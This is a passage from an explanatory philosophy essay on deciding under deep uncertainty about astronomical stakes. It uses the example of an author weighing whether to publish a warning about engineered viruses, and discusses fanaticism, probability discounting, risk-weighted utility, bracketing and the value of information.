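A degree of 1 would be full support for publishing, and −1 full support for not publishing. With the lower end at 0.499, the degree is about 0.99. It rises smoothly to 1 as the lower end approaches 0.5. Larger stakes don't change the degree, because they multiply the midpoint and the half-width by the same factor.

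Mogensen praised the objections to maximality but was unsure what the degrees mean. Maximality is a rule for judging whether one act should be preferred to another, which seems to be a yes-or-no question. The author has a similar problem, because she can't publish to degree 0.5. She could use the degree to decide how much longer to investigate, but she will still need a cut-off to decide whether to publish.

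Clifton objected that the formula violates independence, the principle that consequences common to both acts shouldn't affect the choice between them. The total risk of catastrophe can cause such a violation. Suppose the author has three probability functions, which put the risk without the essay at 20, 10 and 5 per cent, and q is 0.65 under the middle function and 0.45 under the other two. If she calculates the expected value of publishing relative to not publishing, it ranges from −0.8 to 2.4 lives, and the formula favours publishing to degree 0.5, as before. If she instead calculates the total expected value of the world under each act, the functions with the highest and lowest risk set the ends of both ranges. Publishing is slightly worse under both of those functions, so the formula now favours not publishing, but only to a degree of less than a billionth.

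A rule that took the midpoint of the differences between the acts would avoid this, and Clifton would explore rules of that kind. But such a rule can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He wasn't sure that this is unacceptable for preferences that come in degrees.

His main worry about Vinding's proposal was practical. He thinks the boundaries of our representors are hopelessly fuzzy, so we often couldn't say whether one act is preferable to another even to some degree. The author chose 0.45 and 0.65, but she might just as easily have chosen 0.35 and 0.55, which would change the degree from 0.5 to −0.5 and reverse the essay's recommendation. Vinding allows degrees to be vague, and a vague degree could still be clearly positive where the evidence leans more heavily one way.

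## What enormous stakes do to a tiny expected effect

If the author settles on a single q of 0.505, her essay lowers the risk by 10⁻¹¹ in expectation. That saves an expected 0.08 lives among people now alive, but counting future generations makes the figure enormous. Some philosophers take this as a reason to put work on existential risk ahead of almost everything else, while others take it as a sign that the calculation has gone wrong.

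### Counting future lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, this makes room for

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 100 million (10⁸) lives in expectation. Bostrom also gives an estimate of 10⁵² lives for a future in which minds run on computers across the reachable universe. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he writes, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His figures actually multiply to 10³⁰.

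*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) lists several possible futures, from humanity staying on Earth to humanity settling the galaxy. The table applies four of the paper's figures, and Bostrom's 10¹⁶, to the essay.

| Future | Lives at stake | Expected lives if q is 0.505 | If q is 0.495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species survives | 10¹⁴ | 1,000 | −1,000 |
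| Earth, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100,000 | −100,000 |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ | −10¹⁶ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁵ | −10²⁵ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁴ | −10³⁴ |

With 8 billion lives at stake, an author who valued her month at a hundredth of a life needed a q above 0.500625. With 10³⁶ lives at stake, q need exceed one half by only 5 × 10⁻³⁰. The value of her time then has almost no bearing on the decision. Neither does the size of the essay's effect, since an effect a million times smaller would still be worth 10¹⁹ lives. The decision depends almost entirely on whether the expected effect is positive or negative, and that depends on q, the input for which she has the least evidence.

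Side effects she could otherwise ignore matter too. If the essay draws a few researchers away from work on AI, and so raises the risk from AI by 2 × 10⁻¹¹, that increase outweighs the essay's whole expected benefit. Similarly, Bostrom thinks saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", than through the lives saved.

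The largest scenario also tends to determine the total. Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 0.01 per cent credence that humanity will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number. The author would therefore need to know whether her essay helps in the one case in 10,000 where humanity settles the galaxy. If q is 0.495 in that case and 0.505 in all the others, where 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, publishing gains about 10⁵ expected lives in the ordinary cases and loses 10²¹ in the galactic case. She can learn little about how q differs between these cases from evidence about how today's officials respond to warnings.

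### Whether the calculations are inflated

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts based on his paper of the same name, Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's greatly overstate the value of reducing risk. One of his criticisms is that the 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's calculation has to be a reduction in the risk over ten million centuries, because the 10¹⁶ lives all come into existence only if humanity survives that long. An essay about engineered viruses, however, mostly affects the risk in the next few decades.

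This makes an apparently tiny reduction very hard to achieve. To raise the chance of surviving ten million centuries by 10⁻⁸, someone must bring that chance to at least 10⁻⁸. If the risk is the same in every century, call it r, this requires

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

so r can be at most about 1.8 in a million. People who consider existential risk urgent usually think that it is far higher than this, at least in the present century.

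A reduction d in this century's risk is worth much less if the danger continues in later centuries. With a constant risk r per century and n lives in each century, the reduction is worth d × n/r lives, because humanity can expect to last only about 1/r centuries. With 10 billion lives per century and a risk of 20 per cent, the essay's reduction of 10⁻¹¹ is worth half a life. At a risk of 1 per cent it is worth 10 lives, and at one in a million, 100,000. So on this model, the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less reason they have to value a small reduction in the danger.

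Thorstad also criticises calculations that ignore other risks and assume very large populations. Preventing a plague secures a long future only if no other disaster, such as nuclear war, ends humanity soon afterwards. A planet that could support many billions of people may contain far fewer if birth rates stay low.

The usual reply is that the danger may be concentrated in the next few centuries, after which better institutions or settlements on other planets would make humanity safe. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for this. But even if the author gives only a one-in-a-thousand credence to a future in which the risk soon falls to almost nothing and humanity fills the Milky Way, the essay is still worth 10²² lives in expectation. Thorstad's corrections matter a great deal to someone who works with one moderate model of the future, but much less to someone who lets an unlikely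 but vast future dominate the sum. The dispute is therefore about whether the author should let it dominate.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Pascal's mugging, which Karnofsky used to test his formula, is the standard example of an unlikely outcome dominating a decision. Yudkowsky's 2007 version used a threat, which Bostrom replaced with a promise in 2009. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) describes a mugger who promises someone who maximises expected value that he will create an astronomical amount of value for her if she hands over her wallet.

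Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he can do it. If he then promises something worth 10³⁰ wallets, the expected value of paying is 10¹⁰ wallets. If she becomes more sceptical, he raises the promise. She can consistently refuse if her credence falls faster than his promise grows, as it does when a normal prior shrinks a rough estimate. But the rule of maximising expected value doesn't guarantee that her credence will fall that fast.

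The essay's argument differs from the mugging because an engineered plague is a real possibility that many people have reason to fear, whereas the only evidence for the mugger's powers is his word. In both cases, a very large payoff makes up for a very small chance of affecting it.

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, a large enough good at that probability is better. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls this recklessness and shows how hard it is to avoid. In its example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. She accepts, and he keeps offering ten times as many years at 99.9 per cent of the previous probability. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them she has less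 than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any more life.

Any theory of such choices has to do one of three things:

- **Recklessness:** it recommends giving up a sure good, however large, for some enormous good at a minute probability.
- **Timidity:** it sometimes allows a slight loss of probability to outweigh any gain in the payoff, however large.
- **Non-transitivity:** it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

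Most people want to stop trading somewhere, which suggests timidity, but Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity also has strange results. Suppose a rescue has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A redesign would save 10,000 instead, except that in 1 per cent of the cases where the original would have worked, it would save 999. This seems a clear improvement, because a rescue that works will almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst it will save one fewer. Each further redesign multiplies the larger number by ten and saves one fewer person in that same 1 per cent of cases. After 1,000 redesigns, the rescue has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can say that this is no better than the original rescue, but it must then deny that every redesign was an improvement.

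Timidity can also make a choice depend on what exists in places the choice can't affect. For example, if the value of the world has an upper limit, and distant galaxies already contain enough happy people to bring it close to that limit, then helping hundreds of millions of poor people on Earth adds almost no value.

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) concludes that we should accept fanaticism. The most obvious objection is that it is absurd to let someone die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an enormous benefit. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

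Wilkinson then presents a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose that saving 1,000 people for certain is better than saving any number of people with some small probability e. Saving one person for certain may or may not also be better than saving any number with probability e. If it isn't, the ranking changes when we multiply all the numbers of lives by 1,000, even though the structure of the choice is the same. If it is, and the same holds for every smaller good, then there must be two probabilities between e and 1, as close together as we like, such that a trivial good at the higher one is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

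Wilkinson is less convincing when he answers the philosopher Bradley Monton's argument that we live only once and so can't rely on long-run averages. He replies that the value of the world depends on countless decisions by different people, and that fanatical choices will do good overall if enough people make them. This works for independent gambles, such as donations to many separate medical projects. But a million essays about one catastrophe aren't independent gambles, because humanity either suffers it or doesn't. Together the essays could still lower its probability, but there is only one humanity, so there are no other outcomes to average over.

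Beckstead and Thomas show that someone unsure whether fanaticism is correct cannot compromise by giving it a small weight if she uses expected value to combine theories. A reckless theory assigns such high stakes to the decision that it outweighs the others. Baker raises the same problem for a leading account of how to act under moral uncertainty.

Even a committed fanatic needs a value for q to decide whether the essay should be published. If q is 0.505, fanaticism implies that the author should accept almost any harm to herself and others in order to publish it. If q is 0.495, it implies that she should accept the same harm to avoid publishing it.

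### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton and several earlier writers propose treating outcomes with a small enough probability as if they couldn't happen. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Under this rule we can ignore the mugger's offer, however much he promises.

The proposal needs a way to divide the future into outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years counts as one outcome or as a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a probability far below any threshold. They suggest a fix called tail discounting, which orders the possible results from worst to best and ignores both extremes except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a result falls in the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below 1 in 10,000.

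How the threshold applies to the essay depends on how its author describes her choice. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and the essay either lowers or raises a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁹.

If she describes the possible states of the world, catastrophe has a probability of about 0.1 and survival about 0.9. Both are far above the threshold, so she keeps them, and the difference in expected value between publishing and not publishing is still 10⁻¹¹ times the value at stake. If she instead describes the difference she might make, the possible outcomes are that her essay prevents a catastrophe, causes one, or does neither. The first two have probabilities below 10⁻⁹, so she ignores them and concludes that the essay has no effect worth considering.

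Suppose 100 million people could each lower the risk by 10⁻⁹, so that together they could remove the whole 10 per cent. The second description has the awkward implication that none of them has a reason to act, because each has a negligible chance of being decisive. Petra Kosonen develops objections of this kind in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, which the forum post *Summary* condenses. She argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger but doesn't defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.

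The first description seems better for judging how good an act is, since it compares the worlds that might result. An author who mainly wants her own month to achieve something may still prefer the second, but that preference reflects what she cares about, which no threshold can settle.

Discounting can still reduce the value at stake under the first description. If the author gives the settlement of the Milky Way a probability of 1 in 10,000, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 excludes it, and the stakes may fall from 10³² lives to 10¹⁶, while a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 keeps it. The essay's expected value then differs by a factor of 10¹⁶ depending on the threshold, and nobody has a principled way to set it.

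Any sharp threshold also creates a jump in how much a risk counts. Suppose an author ignores risks below one in a million, and her essay would lower a risk from just above that threshold to just below it. She would count the risk in full before publication and ignore it afterwards. She would therefore credit the essay with removing a risk of one in a million, even if it lowered the risk by only one in a billion.

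Kosonen argues elsewhere that people who discount small probabilities are also open to money pumps, because a probability can cross their threshold as events unfold. Suppose a disaster requires two independent events, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000. Its probability is 1 in 4 million, so someone with a threshold of one in a million pays nothing to prevent it. If the first event happens, the probability rises to 1 in 2,000 and she pays. She could foresee this change of mind, and someone who knows her threshold could charge her for it.

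### Background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney looks for a middle way based on a principle almost everyone accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and a higher chance for at least one level. Tarsney proposes that a rational person must avoid dominated options but is otherwise free to choose.

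On its own, this demands very little. Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and a chance p of saving V lives. However large V is, the gamble is more likely than the sure option to save nobody, so it doesn't dominate. But the value of the whole world also depends on many very uncertain things that the choice doesn't affect. Adding this background uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other when neither did before.

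A simple case shows how. Let the background value follow a double exponential curve, which has a peak in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides at a rate set by its scale b. Suppose it is independent of the choice. A chance p of saving V lives then dominates saving s lives for certain, where s is smaller than V, whenever

p(1 − e^(−V/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/b)

If s and V are both much smaller than b, the condition is approximately pV ≥ s, so the author has to use expected lives saved. If V is instead much larger than b, the condition is approximately p ≥ s/b, and increasing V further has no effect.

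If b is 10¹² lives, a 10⁻¹¹ chance of saving 10³⁶ lives dominates saving one life for certain, but if b is 10⁹, it doesn't, and either choice is permissible. No one is required to give in to the mugger if the chance that he is honest is well below 1/b, whatever he promises. Tarsney's approach therefore supports maximizing expected value in moderate gambles without requiring fanaticism.

The argument's weakness is that b is as hard to estimate as anything else in the calculation. The argument requires a background that is independent of the author's choice, so she can't use her uncertainty about humanity's long-term future, because the essay affects whether that future happens. She would have to use her uncertainty about things like the value of life in other galaxies. And if q is below one half, the essay lowers the chance of survival, so the same reasoning favours leaving it unpublished.

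### Expectations that do not exist

All these arguments assume that the value at stake, V, has an expected value. The Pasadena game showed that a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and so have no definite total. The same can happen with a smooth, symmetric curve. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, uses the Cauchy distribution, whose density at a value v is

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²))

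The curve has no defined mean, although it is symmetric about zero and looks much like a normal one. Its tails are heavy, meaning that extreme values become less likely only slowly, so the positive and negative halves contribute infinite amounts in opposite directions. If we average over values from −T to T and let T grow, the result is 0. If we use −T to 2T, it approaches 0.22, and with −T to 1,000T it approaches 2.2. The definition of an expected value gives no reason to prefer any of these results.

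Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined. In his scenario, humanity spreads into many settlements, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them too far apart for any one disaster to reach them all. Each settlement may die out, but it is at least as likely to found a new one. The settlements' combined lifespan is then finite, but its distribution has such a heavy tail that the mean is infinite. If lives in these settlements might be good or bad on average, the total value has heavy tails in both directions and no expected value.

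This story may seem far-fetched, but even a small credence in it causes the problem, because a mixture that gives any non-zero probability to such a distribution and the rest to an ordinary one has no expected value. Wilkinson accepts that some physical event might be able to destroy every settlement at once. He replies that we can't be certain such events are possible, and that the problem returns if they aren't.

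Greaves's advice to estimate only the difference between two acts helps with some choices. If saving a child doesn't change the distant future's probabilities, the difference is one life. But the essay changes the probability that there is a distant future, so the difference is d times an undefined quantity.

One solution is to value outcomes by a utility that grows more slowly than the number of lives, such as its cube root. This makes the extreme results small enough for the average to exist, but it gives up the idea that each additional life matters equally. Wilkinson prefers to extend the definition of expected value. He proposes removing a fraction ε of the probability from each end of the distribution, averaging the rest, and letting ε shrink to zero. This correctly gives the centre of any symmetric distribution.

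In Wilkinson's model, the probability density falls in proportion to 1/v^1.5 for large values. Let the positive tail have weight a₁ and the negative tail a₂, and let humanity reach this future with probability p. For small ε, the trimmed average is approximately

4p²(a₁² − a₂²) / ε

If a₁ is larger than a₂, this grows without limit as ε shrinks. Raising p by even 10⁻¹¹ is therefore better than any finite benefit to people now alive. If a₂ is larger, the same change is worse than any finite harm. Wilkinson calls this implication surprising and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value shares it.

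His method has drawbacks. It violates a form of independence, because mixing two options with the same third option can change how they rank. Trimming both ends equally may also seem arbitrary, though he replies that no other way of trimming treats symmetric distributions correctly. For the author, repairing the expected value in this way brings back the problem that large populations caused. The size of the essay's effect no longer matters, only whether the essay makes survival more likely and whether the good tail is heavier than the bad one.

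### Weighting risks

Someone might hope that caution would limit the influence of enormous stakes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is the best-known way to represent caution without changing the value of outcomes. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of getting at least that improvement. A cautious person might use r(x) = x², so that an improvement with a 50 per cent chance gets only a quarter of its full weight.

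This doesn't prevent fanaticism. A 10⁻¹¹ chance now gets a weight of 10⁻²², but 10³⁶ lives at that weight still count as much as 10¹⁴ lives for certain. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough payoff can always overcome the weighting.

Caution can even make the essay look better. Suppose survival is good, extinction counts as zero, and the essay raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.9 + d. If a cautious person weights survival by the square of its probability, the essay raises that weight from 0.81 by about 1.8d. A risk-neutral person's weight rises by only d, so the cautious person values the essay almost twice as highly, as a kind of insurance.

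The result can reverse if survival might be terrible. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* that someone who cares about total welfare and is sufficiently averse to risk should prefer to hasten extinction. Let a good long future be worth W, a miserable one −W and extinction 0, with probabilities g, m and 1 − g − m. The risk-weighted value is

W × (−1 + r(1 − m) + r(g))

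Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and a surviving world has a 52 per cent chance of being good. Then the overall chance of a good future, g, is 0.468, and the overall chance of a bad one, m, is 0.432. A risk-neutral person gains 0.04Wd from lowering the risk of extinction by d. With r(x) = x², the same reduction loses about 0.059Wd, because it makes the worst outcome slightly more likely and the rule gives that outcome extra weight. Under this rule, lowering the risk is an improvement only if a surviving world has more than about a 54.6 per cent chance of being good. The 50.1 per cent credence that restored most of Kruus's estimate is well below that threshold.

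One reply accepts the rule but disputes the numbers. People generally try to make their descendants happy rather than miserable, and if the chance of a good future is 70 or 80 per cent, moderate caution still favours survival. Greaves and MacAskill hold that their case for giving priority to the far future withstands plausible degrees of risk aversion. But their case also covers improving the future if humanity survives, which a cautious person has good reason to support, so it could withstand risk aversion even if the case for preventing extinction did not.

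Another reply is that the rule may not belong in ethics. Buchak's theory lets people choose how much risk to accept in pursuing their own goals. Wilkinson observes that when the outcomes are other people's lives, the degree of caution can't come from the agent's preferences, and it is unclear what would justify it. He also cites arguments for risk neutrality in moral decisions, including one by the economist John Harsanyi, who derived it from rationality conditions and respect for the preferences of everyone affected.

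Tarsney's argument offers a further reply, because Buchak's theory never recommends a stochastically dominated option. If the author's uncertainty about the rest of the world is large enough compared with the good and bad futures, a cautious person and a risk-neutral one will mostly rank acts the same way. The reply fails for the largest futures, which make the stakes enormous, because W then exceeds any plausible background uncertainty.

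## What can guide the choice instead

An author who can't tell whether her essay helps or harms could leave the effects she can't judge out of her decision, or try to learn more about them. She could also judge a whole policy of publishing instead of one essay, or rely on reasons that don't depend on the total consequences.

### Setting aside unclear effects

Many people buy malaria nets to save children and ignore what the nets might do to the world's population in a century. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to turn this habit of bracketing unclear effects into an exact rule in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. As under maximality, they treat a comparison between two acts as clear if all functions in the representor rank the acts the same way, but they apply this test to the effects on individuals and groups as well as on the whole world.

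Suppose publishing the essay would please one reader and cause a government to move an emergency medical team from one of two towns to the other. The author has no idea which town would get the team, so her probability functions give each town every probability from 0 to 1 of getting it. The town that gets the team gains 10 units of welfare, and the town that relied on it loses 20. One resident stands for each town.

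| Who | Change if the team goes north | Change if it goes south | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Northern resident | 10 | −20 | −20 to 10 |
| Southern resident | −20 | 10 | −20 to 10 |
| Both residents together | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Future generations | unclear | unclear | −1,000 to 3,000 |

The bottom-up version of bracketing begins with individuals. Publishing is better for the northern resident only if the team has more than a two-thirds chance of going north, and better for the southern resident only if that chance is below a third. The functions therefore disagree about each resident, and also about future generations. The bottom-up version leaves all of them out and favours publishing because the reader gains 1 unit.

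The top-down version uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. The two residents together lose 10 units wherever the team goes, and adding the reader makes the total loss 9 under every function. Adding future generations would make the total unclear, so the largest group with a clear comparison is these three people, and the verdict is not to publish. In other cases there may be several such groups, and if their verdicts conflict, the top-down version gives no verdict.

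Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because of cases like this one. If publishing had no effect on future generations, it would make the total worse by 9 units wherever the team went, and the bottom-up version would still recommend it. Using the bottom-up version only when the total is unclear wouldn't solve the problem, because adding future generations makes the total unclear but leaves the two towns' loss as certain as before.

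The top-down version also has an odd result. Publishing comes out better if the author considers only the northern resident and one reader, or only the southern resident and another reader. But it comes out worse if the author considers all four, because together they lose 8 units. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because the residents' certain loss appears only when we consider both residents at once.

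*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), shared second prize in the 2026 competition and defends the version of bracketing that Kollin and colleagues rejected. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. On this view, the reader could object if the author stayed silent, but neither resident could object if she published, because given what she believes, publishing isn't clearly worse for either of them.

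In support, Impartial Partially describes a case from Kagan about an infinite line of people, with exactly one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at every level, so the list of levels stays the same even though everyone has gained. The case shows that comparing individuals can matter when there is no total to compare. It helps less with the two towns, where there is a total and the author knows that one of the residents will lose 20 units.

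Mogensen, one of the competition's judges, doubted that the bottom-up version even gives the verdict its defender wants. In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, he invented the name "Twiggy" for whoever would have the high level of welfare under the rejected option. If we likewise call whichever resident loses the team "Twiggy", then Twiggy is certain to lose 20 units from publishing and the other resident is certain to gain 10. The bottom-up version now includes both residents and recommends not publishing. Its verdict therefore depends on whether we identify the residents by where they live or by what happens to them.

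### People, moments and regions

DiGiovanni had raised a similar worry in 2025 about how to group effects. If the author says she is confident the essay will please its readers and clueless about everything else, then under bracketing, she should publish. But she could just as well say she is confident it will draw some attackers' attention to engineered viruses and clueless about everything else, and then she should not publish.

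*Impartial Partially* replies that individual people are the right units. For each person, we combine all the effects on that person's life before asking whether the comparison is clear, so the author can't pick the effects she likes. This gives a definite but strange answer in the running example.

With an effect of 10⁻⁹ either way and q between 0.45 and 0.65, publishing changes each living person's chance of surviving by between −10⁻¹⁰ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. For someone who never reads the essay, that is the only effect, and it could be good or bad, so the bottom-up version leaves him out. A reader also gains from the essay itself, perhaps the equivalent of an extra hour of life. An hour is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ of a 70-year life, which is thousands of times larger than the possible loss, so publishing is clearly better for her. It is clearly worse for the author if she values her month of editing at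 a hundredth of a life. With 4,000 readers, publishing is better under the bottom-up version if the average reader gains the equivalent of more than about an hour and a half of life, regardless of the risk of catastrophe that was the author's reason for writing.

The top-down version recommends publishing if the average gain is above about two hours, and not publishing if it is below about 23 minutes. In between, it makes no recommendation. Suppose the readers gain 0.012 of a life in total. The author loses 0.01, so she and her readers together gain 0.002, which favours publishing. But 30 million people who never read the essay gain at most 0.009 of a life, so they and the author together lose under every function, which favours not publishing. Adding all the readers to this second group makes its total unclear. The largest groups with clear totals therefore support opposite choices.

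These calculations leave out people who don't exist yet. Clifton pointed out in a comment on the prize-winning essay that many future people will exist only if we choose one act, and many others only if we choose the alternative. If never existing counts as zero welfare, publishing the essay is clearly better for every happy person who will exist only if it's published, and clearly worse for every happy person who will exist only if it isn't. The bottom-up version then has to include both groups, and the author can't tell which matters more.

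Impartial Partially questions whether someone who never exists has any level of welfare, but argues that we still have a reason not to create a person who would suffer terribly. If that reason conflicts with a benefit to someone else and nobody can say which is stronger, the theory should give no verdict. This is consistent, but it loses much of the guidance that made bracketing attractive.

Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better than people as the units. The author can't say whether publishing makes some region better or worse in the year 3000, so she can leave that region out without asking who will live there. However, regions don't seem to matter morally as people do. Clifton describes this as a trade-off between a version that has a good moral basis but gives little guidance and a version that gives more guidance but has a poor moral basis. DiGiovanni,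 who also helped devise bracketing, told Aldred and Tremlett that moments in people's lives are even more plausible units than whole people. He doubts that any of the best-motivated versions will guide action.

Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose readers slightly prefer the full essay to a short version, and the short version to nothing. For everyone else, publishing the full essay is clearly worse than publishing nothing, but it is unclear how the short version compares with either. Bracketing may then rank the full essay above the short version, the short version above nothing, and nothing above the full essay. Kollin and colleagues avoid the worst consequences by first excluding any plan that requires a clearly worse choice along the way, then comparing the remaining plans as wholes. They admit that this rule may not require people to gather information even when they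 obviously should.

### Learning the sign

Information is valuable to the author only if it could change what she does. To see how valuable it could be, suppose that her beliefs about d follow a normal curve with mean m = 10⁻¹¹ and standard deviation t = 10⁻⁹. If she has to choose now, she publishes and expects to lower the risk by 10⁻¹¹. If she could learn d exactly, she would publish when it was positive and otherwise keep the essay in the drawer, for an average risk reduction of

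m Φ(m/t) + t φ(m/t) ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, about 0.4 near the middle. Subtracting the 10⁻¹¹ she could expect without learning anything leaves 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ as the value of perfect information, about forty times the expected effect of publishing. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is about 3 lives.

She can't get perfect information, only another estimate with some error s. Seeing it will move her expected d by an amount with a standard deviation of

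u = t² / √(t² + s²)

Putting u in place of t in the formula gives the value of that estimate.

| Error of the new estimate | Value as a risk reduction | Value in lives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.28 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.007 |
| 10⁻⁶ | almost zero | almost zero |

A model built from guesses was assumed earlier to have an error of 10⁻⁷. Another estimate with that error is worth 0.007 of a life, which justifies about three weeks' work at the value the author places on her time. An estimate with an error of 10⁻⁸ would be forty times more valuable, but to get one by observing frequencies she would need nearly two quadrillion worlds in each arm of her imaginary experiment.

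She may do better by looking for specific dangers in the draft. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of containing a passage that would help an attacker, and that publishing it with that passage would cause 8 deaths on average. A specialist who would certainly notice the passage saves 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 of a life on average, five times the essay's expected benefit of 0.08. The specialist can do this without knowing the essay's total effect.

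An author whose q is a range can also gain from enquiries. Suppose an enquiry has a 1 in 100 chance of revealing whether the essay helps or harms. If she would otherwise not publish, a successful enquiry lets her publish a helpful essay, so the enquiry is worth 0.08q of a life, or between 0.036 and 0.052. If she would otherwise publish, it lets her hold back a harmful essay, so the enquiry is worth 0.08(1 − q), or between 0.028 and 0.044. Either way, enquiring first is better under every function.

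This assumes that the enquiry itself doesn't affect the risk. But asking twenty people how an attacker might use the essay spreads the idea to all of them. At a q of 0.45, the enquiry's possible harm outweighs the value of what she might learn if it has more than about 4.5 per cent of the essay's effect on the risk. She is then clueless about the enquiry too. A conversation with one trusted specialist probably stays below this limit, but a public call for comments on the draft probably exceeds it.

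Vinding recommends research more generally, and building up flexible resources that people can use once they know more. Keeping the draft is a small example, because the author can publish it later but can't withdraw it once people have read it. But waiting has a downside if the danger is close, and savings or influence help only if whoever controls them later uses them well. Clifton's complaint that nobody can say where their set of probability functions ends also applies here. If the author can't rule out that her enquiries or savings do slightly more harm than good, she can't say they are better under every function.

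### Judging many texts at once

An editor who decides whether a journal will publish warnings about engineered viruses affects many essays at once, and their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example, a text that would lower the risk by 10⁻⁷ on its own lowered it by only 10⁻⁹ because other people would have made most of the same points. The separate effects of 1,000 such texts add up to 10⁻⁶. But if these texts would have replaced one another, a decision that covers all of them changes the risk by up to 10⁻⁴.

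The effects of a larger body of work are also easier to measure. Nobody could detect the effect of one ordinary essay on DNA suppliers, but a researcher could count how many suppliers check their customers before and after a year of warnings, and compare the change with that in a country where the subject got little attention. King, Schneer and White likewise needed many groups of articles to measure an effect on public discussion. Such evidence still concerns only the steps towards a catastrophe.

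Whether a larger body of work makes the sign clearer depends on why the author is unsure of it. If some essays help and others harm for unrelated reasons, the errors average out. Suppose the effect of each essay has a mean of 10⁻¹¹ and a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹. With n independent essays, the chance that they lower the risk overall is Φ(0.01√n), which reaches 84 per cent for 10,000 essays. If the essays share part of their uncertainty, the chance is instead

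Φ( 0.01 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) )

where ρ is the shared part of the variance.

| Number of essays | Nothing shared | One tenth shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 51.2% | 50.4% |
| 10,000 | 84.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 51.3% | 50.4% |

Even if only a tenth of the variance is shared, the chance never rises above 51.3 per cent, however many essays are published. The shared part is probably much larger for warnings about viruses. If public attention tempts attackers more than it alerts officials, every essay has this problem, and publishing more adds to the harm.

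People disagree about whether some policies raise or lower existential risk, even when the policies are much larger than a series of essays. Kollin and colleagues take two examples from Friederich (2025). Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens could help people build weapons as well as prevent pandemics. Both policies could change the risk by far more than a billionth.

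Comparing two ways of publishing may be more useful than asking whether to publish. The author could leave methods of attack out of her essay, and an editor could require the same of every submission. Whatever the average effect of warnings is, the editor's rule should improve it, because it removes some of the likely harms and keeps most of the likely benefits. The author still can't credit her essay with the effect of everyone's essays, since her decision changes only whether hers appears.

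### Reasons that don't depend on the total

Even if DiGiovanni is right about the total consequences, an author still has other kinds of reasons. She has a reason to tell the truth, including about how uncertain the danger is. If she promised an editor the essay, she has a reason to deliver it. Readers who would bear the risk may have a claim to know about it. And if a passage would teach an attacker a method, she has a reason to cut it, even if she can't predict how that would affect the next thousand years.

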